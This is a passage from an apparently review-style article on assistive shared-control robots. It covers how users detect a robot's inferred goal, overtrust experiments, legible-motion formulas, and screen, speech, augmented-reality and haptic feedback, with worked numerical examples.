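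Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going to the tissue is worth 2 more than going to the cup, and *c* is 1. A user who realises that the robot is going for the cup has an 84 percent chance of stepping in. A user who wrongly expects it to go for the tissue sees nothing to gain, so the chance drops to 16 percent. It is also 16 percent for a user who sees the mistake but finds steering so tiring that *c* is 3. Neither of the last two users wanted the cup, but an observer can't tell from how often they step in whether a user missed the mistake or found it too tiring to correct.

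MILE learns an estimate of what the user expects, but its designers choose *c*. If they set it too low for someone with a motor impairment, the robot will assume the user approves of its actions when they are just too tired to correct it. The user is unlikely to find out, because people who teach robots typically can't see what the robot has learned so far (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019, *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*).

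Letting go of the stick can also count as approval. Hoegerman and colleagues built a system that displays its belief as percentages and raises α step by step while the stick is idle. They reasoned that a user who lets go must agree. This is fair if the user has read the display, but the system also raises α when someone lets go just to rest their hand.

### Would better guesses make checking unnecessary?

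If robots guessed right almost every time, users might have little left to judge. Suppose the robot in the invented example is wrong in only 1 of 100 reaches, and an uncorrected mistake still carries a penalty of 10. Leaving the robot alone then gives a total penalty of 10 per hundred reaches, and watching for the 95 percent cue lowers it only to 6.4. Many people wouldn't bother to watch for such a small benefit.

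The answer changes when mistakes are serious. If the two objects are bottles of pills and taking the wrong one carries a penalty of 100, the penalty per hundred reaches is 100 if the user never corrects the robot, 100 if the user always corrects it, and 10.9 if the user relies on the cue.

No software can eliminate every wrong guess, also because some pushes suit two objects equally well. If the robot then relies on common sense, it will tend to make mistakes when the user wants something unusual, which is when it has the least information and most needs the user's correction.

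### Is a stop button enough?

Pressing a stop button is easier for the user than steering, and Spencer and colleagues proved that their method can find a near-optimal policy from stop presses alone. But the proof assumes that the user presses the button when the robot's behaviour stops being good enough, which is hard to judge when the robot's guess about the user's goal is hidden. A user who can't tell whether the arm is heading for the tissue or the cup doesn't know when to press.

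A stop also gives the robot little information about what the user wants instead. With two objects on the table, the robot can switch to the other one, but with six objects, five possibilities remain. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes a way to infer more from a stop. If the user could have corrected the robot but turned it off instead, that choice is evidence that turning it off was the better response. This inference is risky with assistive controls, since a user who has one easy switch and a tiring joystick may press the switch simply because it is easier.

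A stop button is useful in emergencies, but it doesn't help a user who keeps steering after the robot has identified what they want, because stopping the arm doesn't bring them the tissue they were reaching for.

### Trusting the robot too much

A user may also stop checking a robot because it usually works. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari holiday while a robot fed their cat. Each day they chose between a day on safari with no way to phone home and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. As the robot kept feeding the cat, participants quickly came to trust it more and checked less often. In the fourth week the robot failed three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant had spent those days on safari.

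There was some reason to check less, because a long run of successes is evidence that failures are rare. But this evidence is weaker than it seems. A feeder with a 10 percent chance of failing each day would still have about an 11 percent chance of going three weeks without a failure.

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that younger adults trusted a bathing robot less once it began to make errors, but their trust returned to its starting level even though the errors continued. They may have concluded that the errors did them no harm. In the same way, a user whose robot sometimes picks the wrong object could get used to mistakes that are worth correcting.

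In other experiments, people followed a robot's advice when they had reason to doubt it. Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly. According to Ullrich and colleagues, people had not followed a faulty robot in earlier virtual experiments by Robinette's group, which suggests that on-screen studies can miss some over-reliance.

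A robot can also win trust by seeming attentive. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students each searched for cubes with a robot dog that was either good or bad at finding them. Some of the dogs also followed the students around and did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube. The dog then recommended answers to nine visual puzzles, five of them wrong. Students who had worked with an attentive but incompetent dog accepted its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. An incompetent dog that ignored the students had less influence, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). An assistive arm that responds smoothly to every push might win trust in a similar way, even if it had the wrong goal.

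Explaining the robot's information does not necessarily solve the problem. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot tells its user to take medicine at 4 pm, while the user remembers 5 pm. Of those who chose one of the two times, 68 percent went with the robot. So did 46 percent of those who thought the robot had probably caused the discrepancy. When the robot explained itself and showed its records, people blamed the user's memory less often, but their decisions did not change significantly.

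These experiments apply only partly to shared control. A robot might have better information than the user about the way out of a building or the time of a dose, but it can't have better information about whether the user wants a tissue. Over-reliance on an assistive arm is therefore more likely to resemble the safari experiment, where people stopped looking. The participants also weren't steering the robot, and steering may keep people more alert.

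*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) reports that trust fell among participants who saw five or more errors, and that 55 percent were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes than of a person's. Trust ended up high among participants who saw two errors or fewer. So the risk of over-reliance may be greatest with a robot that is usually right, which is the kind designers are trying to build.

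Chen and colleagues had the robot adjust people's trust to match its ability. It estimated a person's trust from whether they stepped in, and it moved the bottles before attempting the glass. People then intervened less than when it started with the glass. For a robot that was likely to drop the glass, the computed strategy was to fail with the bottles on purpose, so that an overly trusting person would step in before the glass broke. Deliberate failure would be a drawback in an arm that someone depends on to eat. The method also deals only with doubts about the robot's skill. A user whose trust matches the arm's ability still needs to know whether it is reaching for the tissue or the cup.

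## Motion that shows which goal the robot has inferred

A robot can reveal its guess by moving in a way that suits one object and not its neighbours. The gripper in the earlier example did this when it swung to the left of the tissue instead of heading straight for it. To plan such a movement, the software must estimate what an observer would conclude from it.

### Scoring a path

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed a way to do this in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, for instance by taking a short path. If a movement would be a long detour on the way to some goal, the observer will think that goal unlikely. With path length as the measure of efficiency, the detour is:

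detour(*g*) = length of the path so far + shortest distance from here to *g* − shortest distance from the start to *g*

An observer who thought all the goals equally likely beforehand would then give goal *g* this probability:

P(*g* | path so far) = exp(−detour(*g*)) / Σ exp(−detour(*h*))

The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the robot's true goal, *G*, at each time *t*:

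legibility = ∫ P(*G* | path up to *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the start of the movement, so a path scores well if it gives the goal away early.

In the scene with the tissue and the cup, the straight path to the tissue involves no detour for a robot heading for the tissue. At the halfway point, it would be a detour of only 0.8 centimetres for a robot heading for the cup. If each centimetre of detour counts as one unit, the observer gives a 69 percent probability that the tissue is the goal. Halfway along the path that swings left, the detour is 5.0 centimetres for the tissue and 9.4 for the cup, which raises that probability to 99 percent. The table gives the probability at three moments, treating the swing as two straight lines.

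| Share of the path covered | Straight path | Path that swings left |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 57% | 84% |
| One half | 69% | 99% |
| Three quarters | 91% | over 99% |

If *f* gives these moments weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.67 and the swing 0.91. Most of the difference comes from the first half of the reach, when the user still has time to respond.

### Exaggeration and its limits

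Dragan's planner starts with the path an observer would expect and adjusts it in small steps. Each step moves every point of the path towards the true goal and away from the others, by whatever amount raises the score. With the tissue and the cup, the path shifts to the left. Animators exaggerate movements for the same reason, but nobody programmed the planner to do so. The exaggeration grows when the goals are closer together or the reach is shorter, and a steeper *f* shifts the exaggeration towards the start of the path.

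With only two goals, however, more exaggeration always raises the score, so the planner would never stop exaggerating. If the gripper swung 30 centimetres to the left instead of 15, the probability of the tissue at the halfway point would rise from 98.8 to 99.9 percent, and the path would be 21 centimetres longer than the straight one. This counts as an improvement because the formula only compares the goals with each other, but a person might wonder whether the robot was heading for either of them. Goal inference has the same weakness when the user's goal is missing from the robot's list.

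In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limit how inefficient the path may become. To find the right limit, according to Dragan's thesis, they showed 297 people a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two targets and asked them to stop the video once they knew which target the dot was heading for. Each person saw one of seven paths, ranging from straight to wildly exaggerated. A moderate limit of 40, on the planner's scale of inefficiency, gave the best average score, but the score hardly fell even at 320.

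This average was misleading. With the most exaggerated path, individuals either guessed at once or waited until the end, which suggests the middle of the movement gave them little information. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident of the correct target with the moderate limit than with either extreme, and with the highest limit they were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither target. The best limit probably differs from scene to scene, and Dragan acknowledges that someone has to tune it.

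### How people responded to legible motion

The first test of the formula, with 432 people recruited online, used hand-designed paths. Participants who judged legibility watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot or a human actor reaching for one of two neighbouring objects, and stopped it when they knew which one. Legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct answers, and predictable paths averaged 5.73. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The advantage was clear for the dot and the robot but weaker for the human actor. Dragan suggests that people lose confidence when a human moves even slightly oddly.

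She then tested legible motion in a shared task. Eighteen people filled tea orders with the two-armed robot, which fetched a coloured cup while the person collected the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people worked out which one the robot was going to fetch 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. Twelve of the 18 liked the robot best when it moved legibly. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference.

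The gain in finishing the whole order was smaller and not statistically significant. Some people started on the right ingredients early but looked back at the robot to make sure. A user of an assistive arm might do the same, and would save less effort than the quick guess suggests. Dragan also gave all the movements the same duration, so the longer legible path took no extra time.

### Showing a belief instead of a goal

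In these experiments, the robot had its own goal and people had to work out what it was. In shared control, the robot's movement has to show what the robot has inferred about the user's goal.

This makes the movement harder to plan. A single push on the joystick can change the robot's estimate of the user's goal, so a path planned from start to finish may soon be out of date. Dragan and Srinivasa listed planning legible motion on the fly in complex situations as a remaining challenge.

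One solution is to choose each action separately. In *Legible Action Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhu, Gabler and Wollherr had a robot and a person take turns placing Lego bricks. Only the robot knew which of three shapes they were building. It estimated which shape the person had in mind and, if that was the wrong one, chose a brick that would correct the impression, even if a closer brick was more efficient. Once the person seemed to understand, the robot went back to choosing the closest brick. The ten participants rated this robot as more efficient and more helpful than one that always took the closest brick.

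Liu and colleagues also score one action at a time, but for shared control.

### Scoring a single step

Their measure treats the robot's movement as though a user had made it, and compares how likely that movement would be under different goals. Let *G* be the goal the robot thinks most likely, and *r* the rival goal that the movement fits best. The legibility of a movement *a* from position *x* is:

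*L*(*a*) = log P(*a* | *x*, *G*) − log P(*a* | *x*, *r*)

The probabilities come from the same noisily rational user model that the robot uses to interpret the joystick. Substituting that model gives:

*L*(*a*) = β × (progress towards *G* − progress towards *r*) + log *Z*(*r*) − log *Z*(*G*)

As in the earlier calculation, the effort penalty drops out and the two *Z* terms cancel in the symmetrical layout of the tissue and the cup. This leaves β times the difference in progress, and exp(*L*) gives the odds that the movement favours *G* over *r*.

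Suppose β is 10 per centimetre and the robot has inferred that the user wants the tissue. The table compares 1-centimetre steps in different directions, with angles measured from straight ahead.

| Direction of the step | Progress towards the tissue (cm) | Progress towards the cup (cm) | Odds for the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the tissue (5° left) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 30° left | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.3 to 1 |
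| 60° left | 0.56 | 0.42 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 90° left | 0.07 | −0.09 | 5.3 to 1 |

A step 30 degrees to the left doubles the odds and loses about 10 percent of the progress. The most revealing step is directly sideways, which hardly gets the gripper any closer to the tissue. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the movement that maximizes a combination of legibility and progress:

λ × *L*(*a*) − distance left to *G* after the step

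The number λ sets how much legibility matters. When λ is 0, the gripper goes straight to the tissue. In this scene, with distances in centimetres, the best direction is 30 degrees when λ is 0.3 and 60 degrees when λ is 1. The software considers only directions within a cone around the straight line to the goal, which also limits exaggeration.

The odds are more useful for ranking movements than for predicting what a person will think, because people see movement much less precisely than these odds require. Halfway along the straight path, an observer who could judge each centimetre this finely would give odds of about 3,600 to 1 that the tissue was the goal, and would not need the movement to be exaggerated.

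The measure also does not account for what the user has already seen. Zhu and colleagues' robot stopped adjusting its motion for legibility once the person had understood its goal, but a robot using this measure may keep exaggerating its movements.

*L* also doesn't depend on how sure the robot is. The robot's own command swings just as far to the left when the tissue is 51 percent likely as when it is 99 percent likely. The robot's confidence affects the gripper's motion only through the blending weight, α. If the user pushes straight towards the tissue and the robot aims 30 degrees left, the gripper moves about 15 degrees left when α is 0.4 and about 25 degrees left when α is 0.8. The signal is therefore weaker when the robot is unsure, which seems right.

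Relying on α in this way has two problems. When the user lets go of the stick, α jumps to 1 whatever the robot's belief, so the gripper makes the full swing even if the robot only slightly favours the tissue. The user could easily mistake this for certainty. Liu and colleagues' rule also gives the robot more control as the gripper approaches its goal, so the signal is weakest at the start of the reach. Dragan and colleagues' formula gives the start the most weight, because an early signal leaves more time for a correction.

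### Testing it with users

Liu and colleagues also tested legible motion in their simulation with 20 people. Without legible motion, participants could hardly tell what the robot had guessed. They named the guess correctly in 54 percent of trials and felt understood in 38 percent. Both figures rose to 96 percent with λ at 5 and to 99 percent with λ at 10. Participants also pushed the stick about half as much.

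More legible motion did not always improve how well people felt they had worked with the robot. As λ increased, ratings of how intuitive the robot's behaviour was rose from 3.9 to 6.7 and then to 8.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings of how well people had worked with it rose from 4.3 to 7.0 at the middle setting and were still 7.0 at the highest. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the highest setting and preferred the middle one, although its motion was slightly less clear.

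Fifteen people then used a game controller to steer a real arm to one of two small boxes standing 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion raised the ratings for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 and for working together from 5.3 to 8.2. The average push on the stick was 27 percent weaker, but the reach took 12 percent longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The push is averaged over time, so the longer reach offsets part of the reduction in effort. Multiplying the average push by the average duration gives a reduction of about 18 percent over the whole reach.

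For someone whose hand tires quickly, lighter steering may be worth an extra second. But Liu and colleagues do not report that any participants had a motor impairment, and the reduction in steering varied a lot from person to person. They also did not stop the real arm to ask people which goal they thought it had inferred, because halting it mid-movement could have been unsafe. The direct evidence that people understood the robot better therefore comes from the simulation, while better understanding of the real arm has to be inferred from the ratings and the lighter steering.

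### If the robot is confidently wrong

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is sure of the wrong goal, which leaves some doubt about the 96 and 99 percent figures. If most of the robot's guesses were right, participants who felt that the arm was cooperating and named their own target would usually have been correct. Users also need to recognize wrong guesses, which may be harder.

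Legible motion should at least help the user notice a wrong guess sooner, because the gripper swings away from the tissue instead of drifting towards the cup. But it also makes the mistake harder to override. Suppose the robot wrongly favours the cup, α is 0.5, and the user pushes 30 degrees to the left. If the robot heads straight for the cup, the gripper still moves about 13 degrees left. If the robot exaggerates by aiming 30 degrees right, the sideways parts of the two commands cancel out and the gripper goes straight ahead.

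Lowering α whenever the user steers against the robot, as Du and colleagues do, would lessen this. People may not make good use of the earlier warning, since *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* found no effect of legible motion on how accurately people corrected a robot.

### Pointing at the goal

Exaggerated motion shows the robot's guess after the robot has made it. Walker (2025), in the University of Washington dissertation *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, instead gives users an input whose effect on the guess they can see. Walker argues that when the robot guesses poorly in a cluttered scene, people start steering differently to make their goal clearer, and that this easily confuses them because they don't know how the software guesses.

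In Walker's system, the user aims the gripper at an object. The software traces a ray from the gripper to the first surface it meets. It starts with the pose that would grasp the object at that point and searches nearby poses for one that avoids collisions. The screen shows this pose as a ghostly copy of the gripper. The user can hold down a button to send the arm there, or aim somewhere else to get a different suggestion.

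A larger search region lets the software help more but can make its suggestions harder to understand. In a small region, the suggestion stays close to where the user pointed and follows the gripper smoothly, but there may be no good grasp there. A large region offers more grasps, but the suggestion may jump to a place the user didn't point at. For example, if the user aims at the tissue, the software can suggest the cup when the region extends 12 centimetres in each direction, but not when it extends 1 centimetre.

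Twenty people, many of them roboticists, used a simulated arm to pick coloured blocks out of a pile and stack them. They averaged 1.1 failed grasps with the pointing system, 2.5 with a system that inferred the goal from the gripper's recent path, and 4.2 without assistance. They also felt that they had more control over the suggestions with the pointing system than with the inferring system. They rated how well they understood the suggestions at 4.6 out of 7 with the pointing system and 4.3 with the inferring system, but this difference was not significant.

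Walker tested only one region, a disc 2 centimetres across, so the experiment shows that pointing can work but doesn't measure how much understanding users lose in exchange for better grasps. Participants pointed with a six-axis mouse, which many people who need assistance could not use. With a two-axis joystick, aiming the gripper would itself require mode changes.

### Where the user sits and what is on the table

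Dragan shows that a path which is clear to a person facing the robot can be hard to read for a person next to it, because much of the exaggerated sideways swing is barely visible from there. To fix this, she calculates the detours as they appear from the observer's position, which makes the robot exaggerate in a different direction. This should be fairly easy for an arm mounted on a wheelchair, because the user's head stays in roughly the same place relative to the arm.

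If a box also hides part of the path, Dragan's planner exaggerates the motion only where the observer can see it. *Legibot* (2024) describes a planner for mobile delivery robots that accounts for where people are looking. It favours paths within the person's field of view, since the person may not watch the whole movement. Someone steering an arm may well be looking at the tissue when the gripper makes the movement that most clearly shows the inferred goal.

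Clutter is a harder problem. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real robots reach for objects and guessed the target partway through. One table held five evenly spaced objects and the other held 20 crowded together. People's guesses were much further from the right object on the crowded table, whichever of two legible planners the robot used. Part of the difference must come from having more objects to choose from.

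The planner that Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues designed for clutter moves the gripper as though the target attracted it and the other objects repelled it. It did better than an established legible planner on the crowded table but not on the tidy one, so a planner's results in a tidy scene are a poor guide to its results in a messy one. Many participants still found its sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother or straighter motion. The experiment did not include a straight path, so it cannot show whether exaggerating the motion helped at all in the clutter.

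The robot can't exaggerate its motion much when the target object has neighbours on both sides. If a phone lies midway between the tissue and the cup, swinging left suggests the tissue and swinging right suggests the cup. The gripper's clearest path is straight ahead, but with β at 10, the first centimetre gives the phone odds of only about 1.04 to 1 over either neighbour. Dragan's planner also chooses the straight path for a goal in the middle.

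Objects in line with each other are difficult for a different reason. If the cup stands directly in front of the tissue, any first step brings the gripper closer to both by almost the same amount, so *L* is close to zero in every direction. Liu and colleagues list such layouts among the cases they have not tested, though their simulation came fairly close, with two targets only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Participants still identified the target from the legible motion almost perfectly, but a small swing is easy to see on a flat screen with two targets.

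A robot can sometimes show which of two objects it is reaching for by how wide it opens its gripper, even when its path doesn't make this clear. Dragan's planner also learned to open the gripper wider than necessary for a large object and less wide for a small one, so if the gripper stays nearly closed on its way to the table, the robot is probably reaching for the tissue.

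## Screens, speech and touch that show the robot's guess

A light on the tissue box would show the robot's guess without changing the arm's path. The designer of such a signal has to choose what it shows and which of the user's senses it reaches. Many studies change both at once, which makes their results hard to compare.

Suppose that after one angled push, the robot's belief is 57 percent that the user wants the tissue and 43 percent that they want the cup. A box around the tissue on a screen shows the inferred goal, and adding the two percentages shows the full belief. Faint copies of the gripper show the planned path to the tissue. A bar filled to 0.4 shows the robot's share of control, while a buzz on the wrist might show only that the robot is unsure.

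The same information can reach the user through a tablet, a voice, a vibrating wristband or augmented reality, in which a headset overlays graphics on the wearer's view of the room. But a wristband can't easily convey a path, and a voice takes a long time to read out a belief about six objects.

A clear signal can also convey less useful information. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked past a mobile robot in a hallway. They moved more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass them on than when it showed where it was going.

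### One robot with four kinds of feedback

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare and colleagues kept the robot's software the same and changed only the feedback. Twenty-five people used a gamepad's two sticks to move a Kinova arm's gripper in three dimensions. The VOSA system guessed their goals from the camera image and their steering.

The sparse screen, on a tablet, drew one box around the object the robot rated most likely. The rich screen drew a box around every candidate, with its name and a confidence score, and coloured the boxes from red for low confidence to green for high. With sparse speech, a voice in the user's headphones named the new object whenever the guess changed. With rich speech, the voice gave the name and score of every object above 40 percent. Once the gripper held something, all four methods did the same for the places where the user might want to put it.

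Participants also used direct teleoperation and VOSA without feedback. They did two tasks under all six conditions, in random order. In the simpler task, they put sports drinks on the top level of a shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom. In the harder one, six objects crowded the table, and participants had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can, in that order, into the right recycling bins.

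In both tasks, all four kinds of feedback increased how much of the time the robot's guess matched the user's goal and reduced the number of times the guess changed. The four did not differ significantly, though the two screens reduced the changes most.

Because the software was the same throughout, feedback could improve the guesses only by changing how people steered. Someone who saw a box around the wrong object could steer more clearly towards the right one. Belsare and colleagues treat each change in the guess as a sign of a correction, but this indirect measure doesn't show how much less people pushed the sticks.

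Feedback had a less consistent effect on trust. In the recycling task, the sparse screen raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, the only significant increase over VOSA without feedback. In the shelving task, it raised the rating from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two increases are nearly equal, so the study gives little reason to think that a sparse screen builds trust only in clutter.

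People's preferences did change with the task. The table shows how many of the 25 participants preferred each way of working.

| Preferred interface | Shelving | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse screen | 6 | 12 |
| Rich screen | 13 | 4 |
| Sparse speech | 3 | 4 |
| Rich speech | 0 | 2 |
| VOSA without feedback | 2 | 1 |
| Direct teleoperation | 1 | 2 |

In the simpler task, 52 percent of participants liked the rich screen best, while 48 percent liked the sparse screen best in the cluttered one. One participant had liked seeing the confidence scores while shelving but said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." After both tasks, participants said they understood the robot's plan better and trusted it more with the screens than with speech.

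Ignoring the numbers may have been reasonable. VOSA's score mostly measures distance, so an object that scores 60 percent isn't necessarily the right one six times in ten. But the scores do show when two objects are nearly tied. If the tissue and the cup were equally far away, the rich screen would give them almost equal scores, while the sparse screen would put a box around one without showing that the other scored almost as high.

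The participants came from a university campus and were 28 years old on average. Belsare and colleagues did not test people with motor impairments and leave that to future work.

### Is the goal enough?

Belsare and colleagues conclude that users need to see only the inferred goal to coordinate better with the robot. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) found that a goal marker alone did not make people more willing to let go of the controls. Twenty-seven people wore a Microsoft HoloLens, an augmented-reality headset, while using a robot arm to grasp four objects on a table. One group saw no graphics about the robot's plans. Another saw a sphere around an object once the probability that it was the user's goal passed 50 percent. The last group saw the sphere and images of the gripper at points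 along its planned path.

Every participant used three levels of assistance (α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99). Averaged over these levels, people without graphics left the controls alone for 33 percent of a successful reach. The sphere raised this to 39 percent, not a significant increase, but the sphere and path together raised it to 58 percent. Ratings of the robot's predictability followed the same pattern, at 2.22 out of 5 without graphics, 2.26 with the sphere and 3.15 with both. Scores on a standard usability questionnaire were 63, 65 and 77 out of 100, in the same order, but these differences were not significant.

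Showing the robot's planned path can help users understand movements that look like mistakes. An arm sometimes has to move away from an object before approaching it because one of its joints has reached its limit. A user who sees only a sphere around the right object may still wonder why the gripper is moving away from it.

The sphere may also have had so little effect because the four objects stood apart, so people could probably tell from the arm's motion which one it was approaching. Belsare and colleagues used a more crowded recycling task and measured whether the robot had the right goal, whereas Brooks and Szafir measured whether people let go. A person can know that the robot has chosen the tissue and still not trust it to get there without knocking over the cup.

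Hoegerman and colleagues found that people also steered less when a screen showed the robot's belief as percentages, so showing a planned path isn't always necessary to reduce steering. Brooks and Szafir did not test the path without the sphere, although a path that ends at the tissue shows the goal even without it.

### Augmented reality on a wheelchair

In a wheelchair, graphics compete with the driver's view of the floor, walls and doorways. In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris (2018) gave drivers a HoloLens that showed how the chair was modifying their commands. The chair predicted where the joystick command would lead over the next two seconds, without guessing a destination, and replaced the command with a safer one if it predicted a collision.

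The headset showed the predicted path as a grey strip on the floor and marked likely collisions with green circles. Two arrows floated in front of the driver, a green one for the joystick command and a red one for the command the chair would follow. A picture from a camera on the back of the seat appeared above the arrows.

Sixteen able-bodied people each drove a course four times. One group saw graphics in a headset for the first three rounds, and the other wore the headset without graphics. The second group was faster in every round, including the fourth, when neither group had graphics, so the groups may have differed in skill from the start.

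But the headset could display graphics only in an area about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high, and some drivers said they rarely noticed the markings on the floor. Many also misunderstood the arrows that showed the robot's share of control, and didn't know whether they were supposed to steer so that the green arrow matched the red one.

Drivers rated the rear view, which mainly showed the room, at 4.1 out of 5. They gave lower ratings to the graphics that explained the software, with 3.1 for the arrows and 2.4 each for the path and the obstacle markers. They also turned their heads less while reversing with the rear view, which could matter to someone who can't easily turn their neck.

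A display could still help when something goes wrong, even if it slows down an ordinary drive. In a later experiment, reported in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) added eye tracking to the headset. They found that the display helped people recover faster when the chair did not respond as they expected. Total driving time would not reveal this kind of benefit.

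### When the user is looking elsewhere

Graphics help only while the user is looking at them. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) therefore combined a HoloLens headset with a wristband in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*. The headset drew a path to each possible goal, using brighter orange for more likely goals. The wristband squeezed the wrist and vibrated when the robot needed help.

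The wristband should stay still while the robot's movement suits every likely goal, and alert the user when the goals start to call for different movements. For each goal, the software compares the best possible step with the step that the robot is about to take. It weights the loss by the robot's belief in that goal and adds up the results. If progress towards the goal is the measure of a good step, this gives:

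need for help = Σ *b*(*g*) × (progress of the best step towards *g* − progress of the robot's step towards *g*)

In the earlier example of the tissue and the cup, a robot with a 50/50 belief that moves straight ahead in 1-centimetre steps loses less than 0.004 centimetres of progress per step when it is 60 centimetres away. At 10 centimetres, it loses about 0.12. If the software were set to prompt the user for help at a loss of 0.1, the gripper would be about 11 centimetres short of the objects by then. At the Jaco's top speed, that leaves the user half a second to respond, so a real system would need a lower threshold or a slower arm.

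The wristband can also prompt the user to give a useful answer. The software predicts how the user might respond to each vibration pattern and picks the one whose response should reveal the most about the goal. If the goal could be on either of two shelves, the motors at the top and bottom of the wrist vibrate in turn to prompt the user to push up or down. For the tissue and the cup, the left and right motors would vibrate in turn to prompt a push left or right.

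Ten people tried the system while playing a game in which they followed a moving target with a mouse. The game was on a screen at right angles to the robot, so they couldn't watch both at once. They used the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, or a display on the game screen that showed the robot's belief and printed a message when the robot needed help.

People scored higher in the game when they had the wristband, with or without the headset. With both devices, they spent less time steering than in any other condition. They also taught the robot more efficiently, which Mullen and colleagues measured by dividing the robot's final belief in the right goal by steering time. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen.

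The channel mattered in Mullen and colleagues' study but made no significant difference to Belsare and colleagues' measures of agreement, perhaps because their participants had nothing else to do and could keep checking the tablet. Mullen and colleagues' participants were busy, and a squeeze on the wrist evidently worked better for them than a printed message, even on the screen they were already watching.

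However, the wristband responds to the robot's uncertainty, so it can miss a mistake the robot makes confidently. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that the user wants the cup, but the user wants the tissue. When the gripper is 10 centimetres from the objects, the software calculates a need for help of only about 0.02 for a step straight to the cup, because it gives the tissue so little weight. The wristband stays still, and a user who has learned to wait for it will not look up.

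### Vibration and force

*Communicating Robot Goals via Haptic Feedback in Manipulation Tasks* (2020) proposed touch as a natural way to show a user which object the robot was heading for. A wristband can convey many other things if the user learns the code. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) gave operators of a simulated robot abstract haptic patterns for "confirmations" and "exceptions" instead of imitating the feel of objects. One pattern can stand for several events, which keeps the hardware simple. Such a pattern could confirm that the robot had settled on a goal, but the user would need another signal to identify the goal.

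A motorized joystick can also push back against the user's hand. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid tested this in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation* (2021) with 12 people who flew a simulated drone on a search-and-rescue mission. The software replaced any unsafe command with the closest safe one, and the user felt a force proportional to the difference between the two. The force improved people's performance and satisfaction, and their commands agreed better with the software's.

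This force shows how strongly the software is overriding the user, but it doesn't show a goal. In an arm that blends commands, it would give a late warning of a wrong guess. Suppose the user pushes straight towards the tissue, the robot moves towards the cup, and α is 0.5. At 60 centimetres, the blended command differs from the user's by 8 percent of a full push, so the user would feel very little. At 10 centimetres, the difference is 45 percent.

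According to *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022), touch cues are good for immediate corrections because they trigger fast reflexes. These reflexes are useful for keeping a car in its lane, but they could mislead a robot that infers the user's goal from steering. If the joystick nudges the user's hand towards a cup and the hand gives way, the robot may interpret the movement as a command and become more certain that the user wants the cup. A wristband is safer because it doesn't move the joystick.

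Users differ on whether they want a joystick that pushes back. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven people preferred a device with force feedback and five preferred an ordinary joystick because it was simple and familiar from gaming.

### Messages that come late or keep changing

In Belsare and colleagues' rich version, a typical spoken announcement about a bottle and a cup was 21 words long. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, that takes more than eight seconds, almost as long as the whole reach took in Liu and colleagues' test with a real arm. The robot's guess may have changed before the voice gets to the second object. One participant found this kind of speech "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all".

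Announcing only the new goal takes less than a second, but if the robot's guess keeps switching between two objects, the user can still hear one announcement after another. A screen works better here because the box marking the guess can move at once, and the user can ignore it until it stops moving. Participants said that changes in the guess were easier to follow on the screen than by ear.

A designer can make the messages steadier by having the robot wait for stronger evidence, but the messages then appear later. A Bayesian robot might have β at 10 per centimetre, as in the earlier example, and a user whose pushes land 10 degrees to the left or right. If the screen always draws a box to mark the more likely object, one push to either side is enough to move the box when the two objects are equally likely. If the screen marks an object only at 70 percent, the user must push three times in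 the same direction before a box appears. Moving the box from the tissue to the cup then takes six pushes the other way, so a wrong box would also stay on the screen longer.

When the robot's confidence in its guess is between 30 and 70 percent, the screen could signal "unsure" by outlining both objects. This would warn the user to keep steering without making them read a row of numbers.

### Displays and legible motion

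No published study seems to compare a display with legible motion in the same shared-control system. Liu and colleagues tested legible motion without a display, and Belsare and colleagues tested displays on an arm that did not exaggerate its motion.

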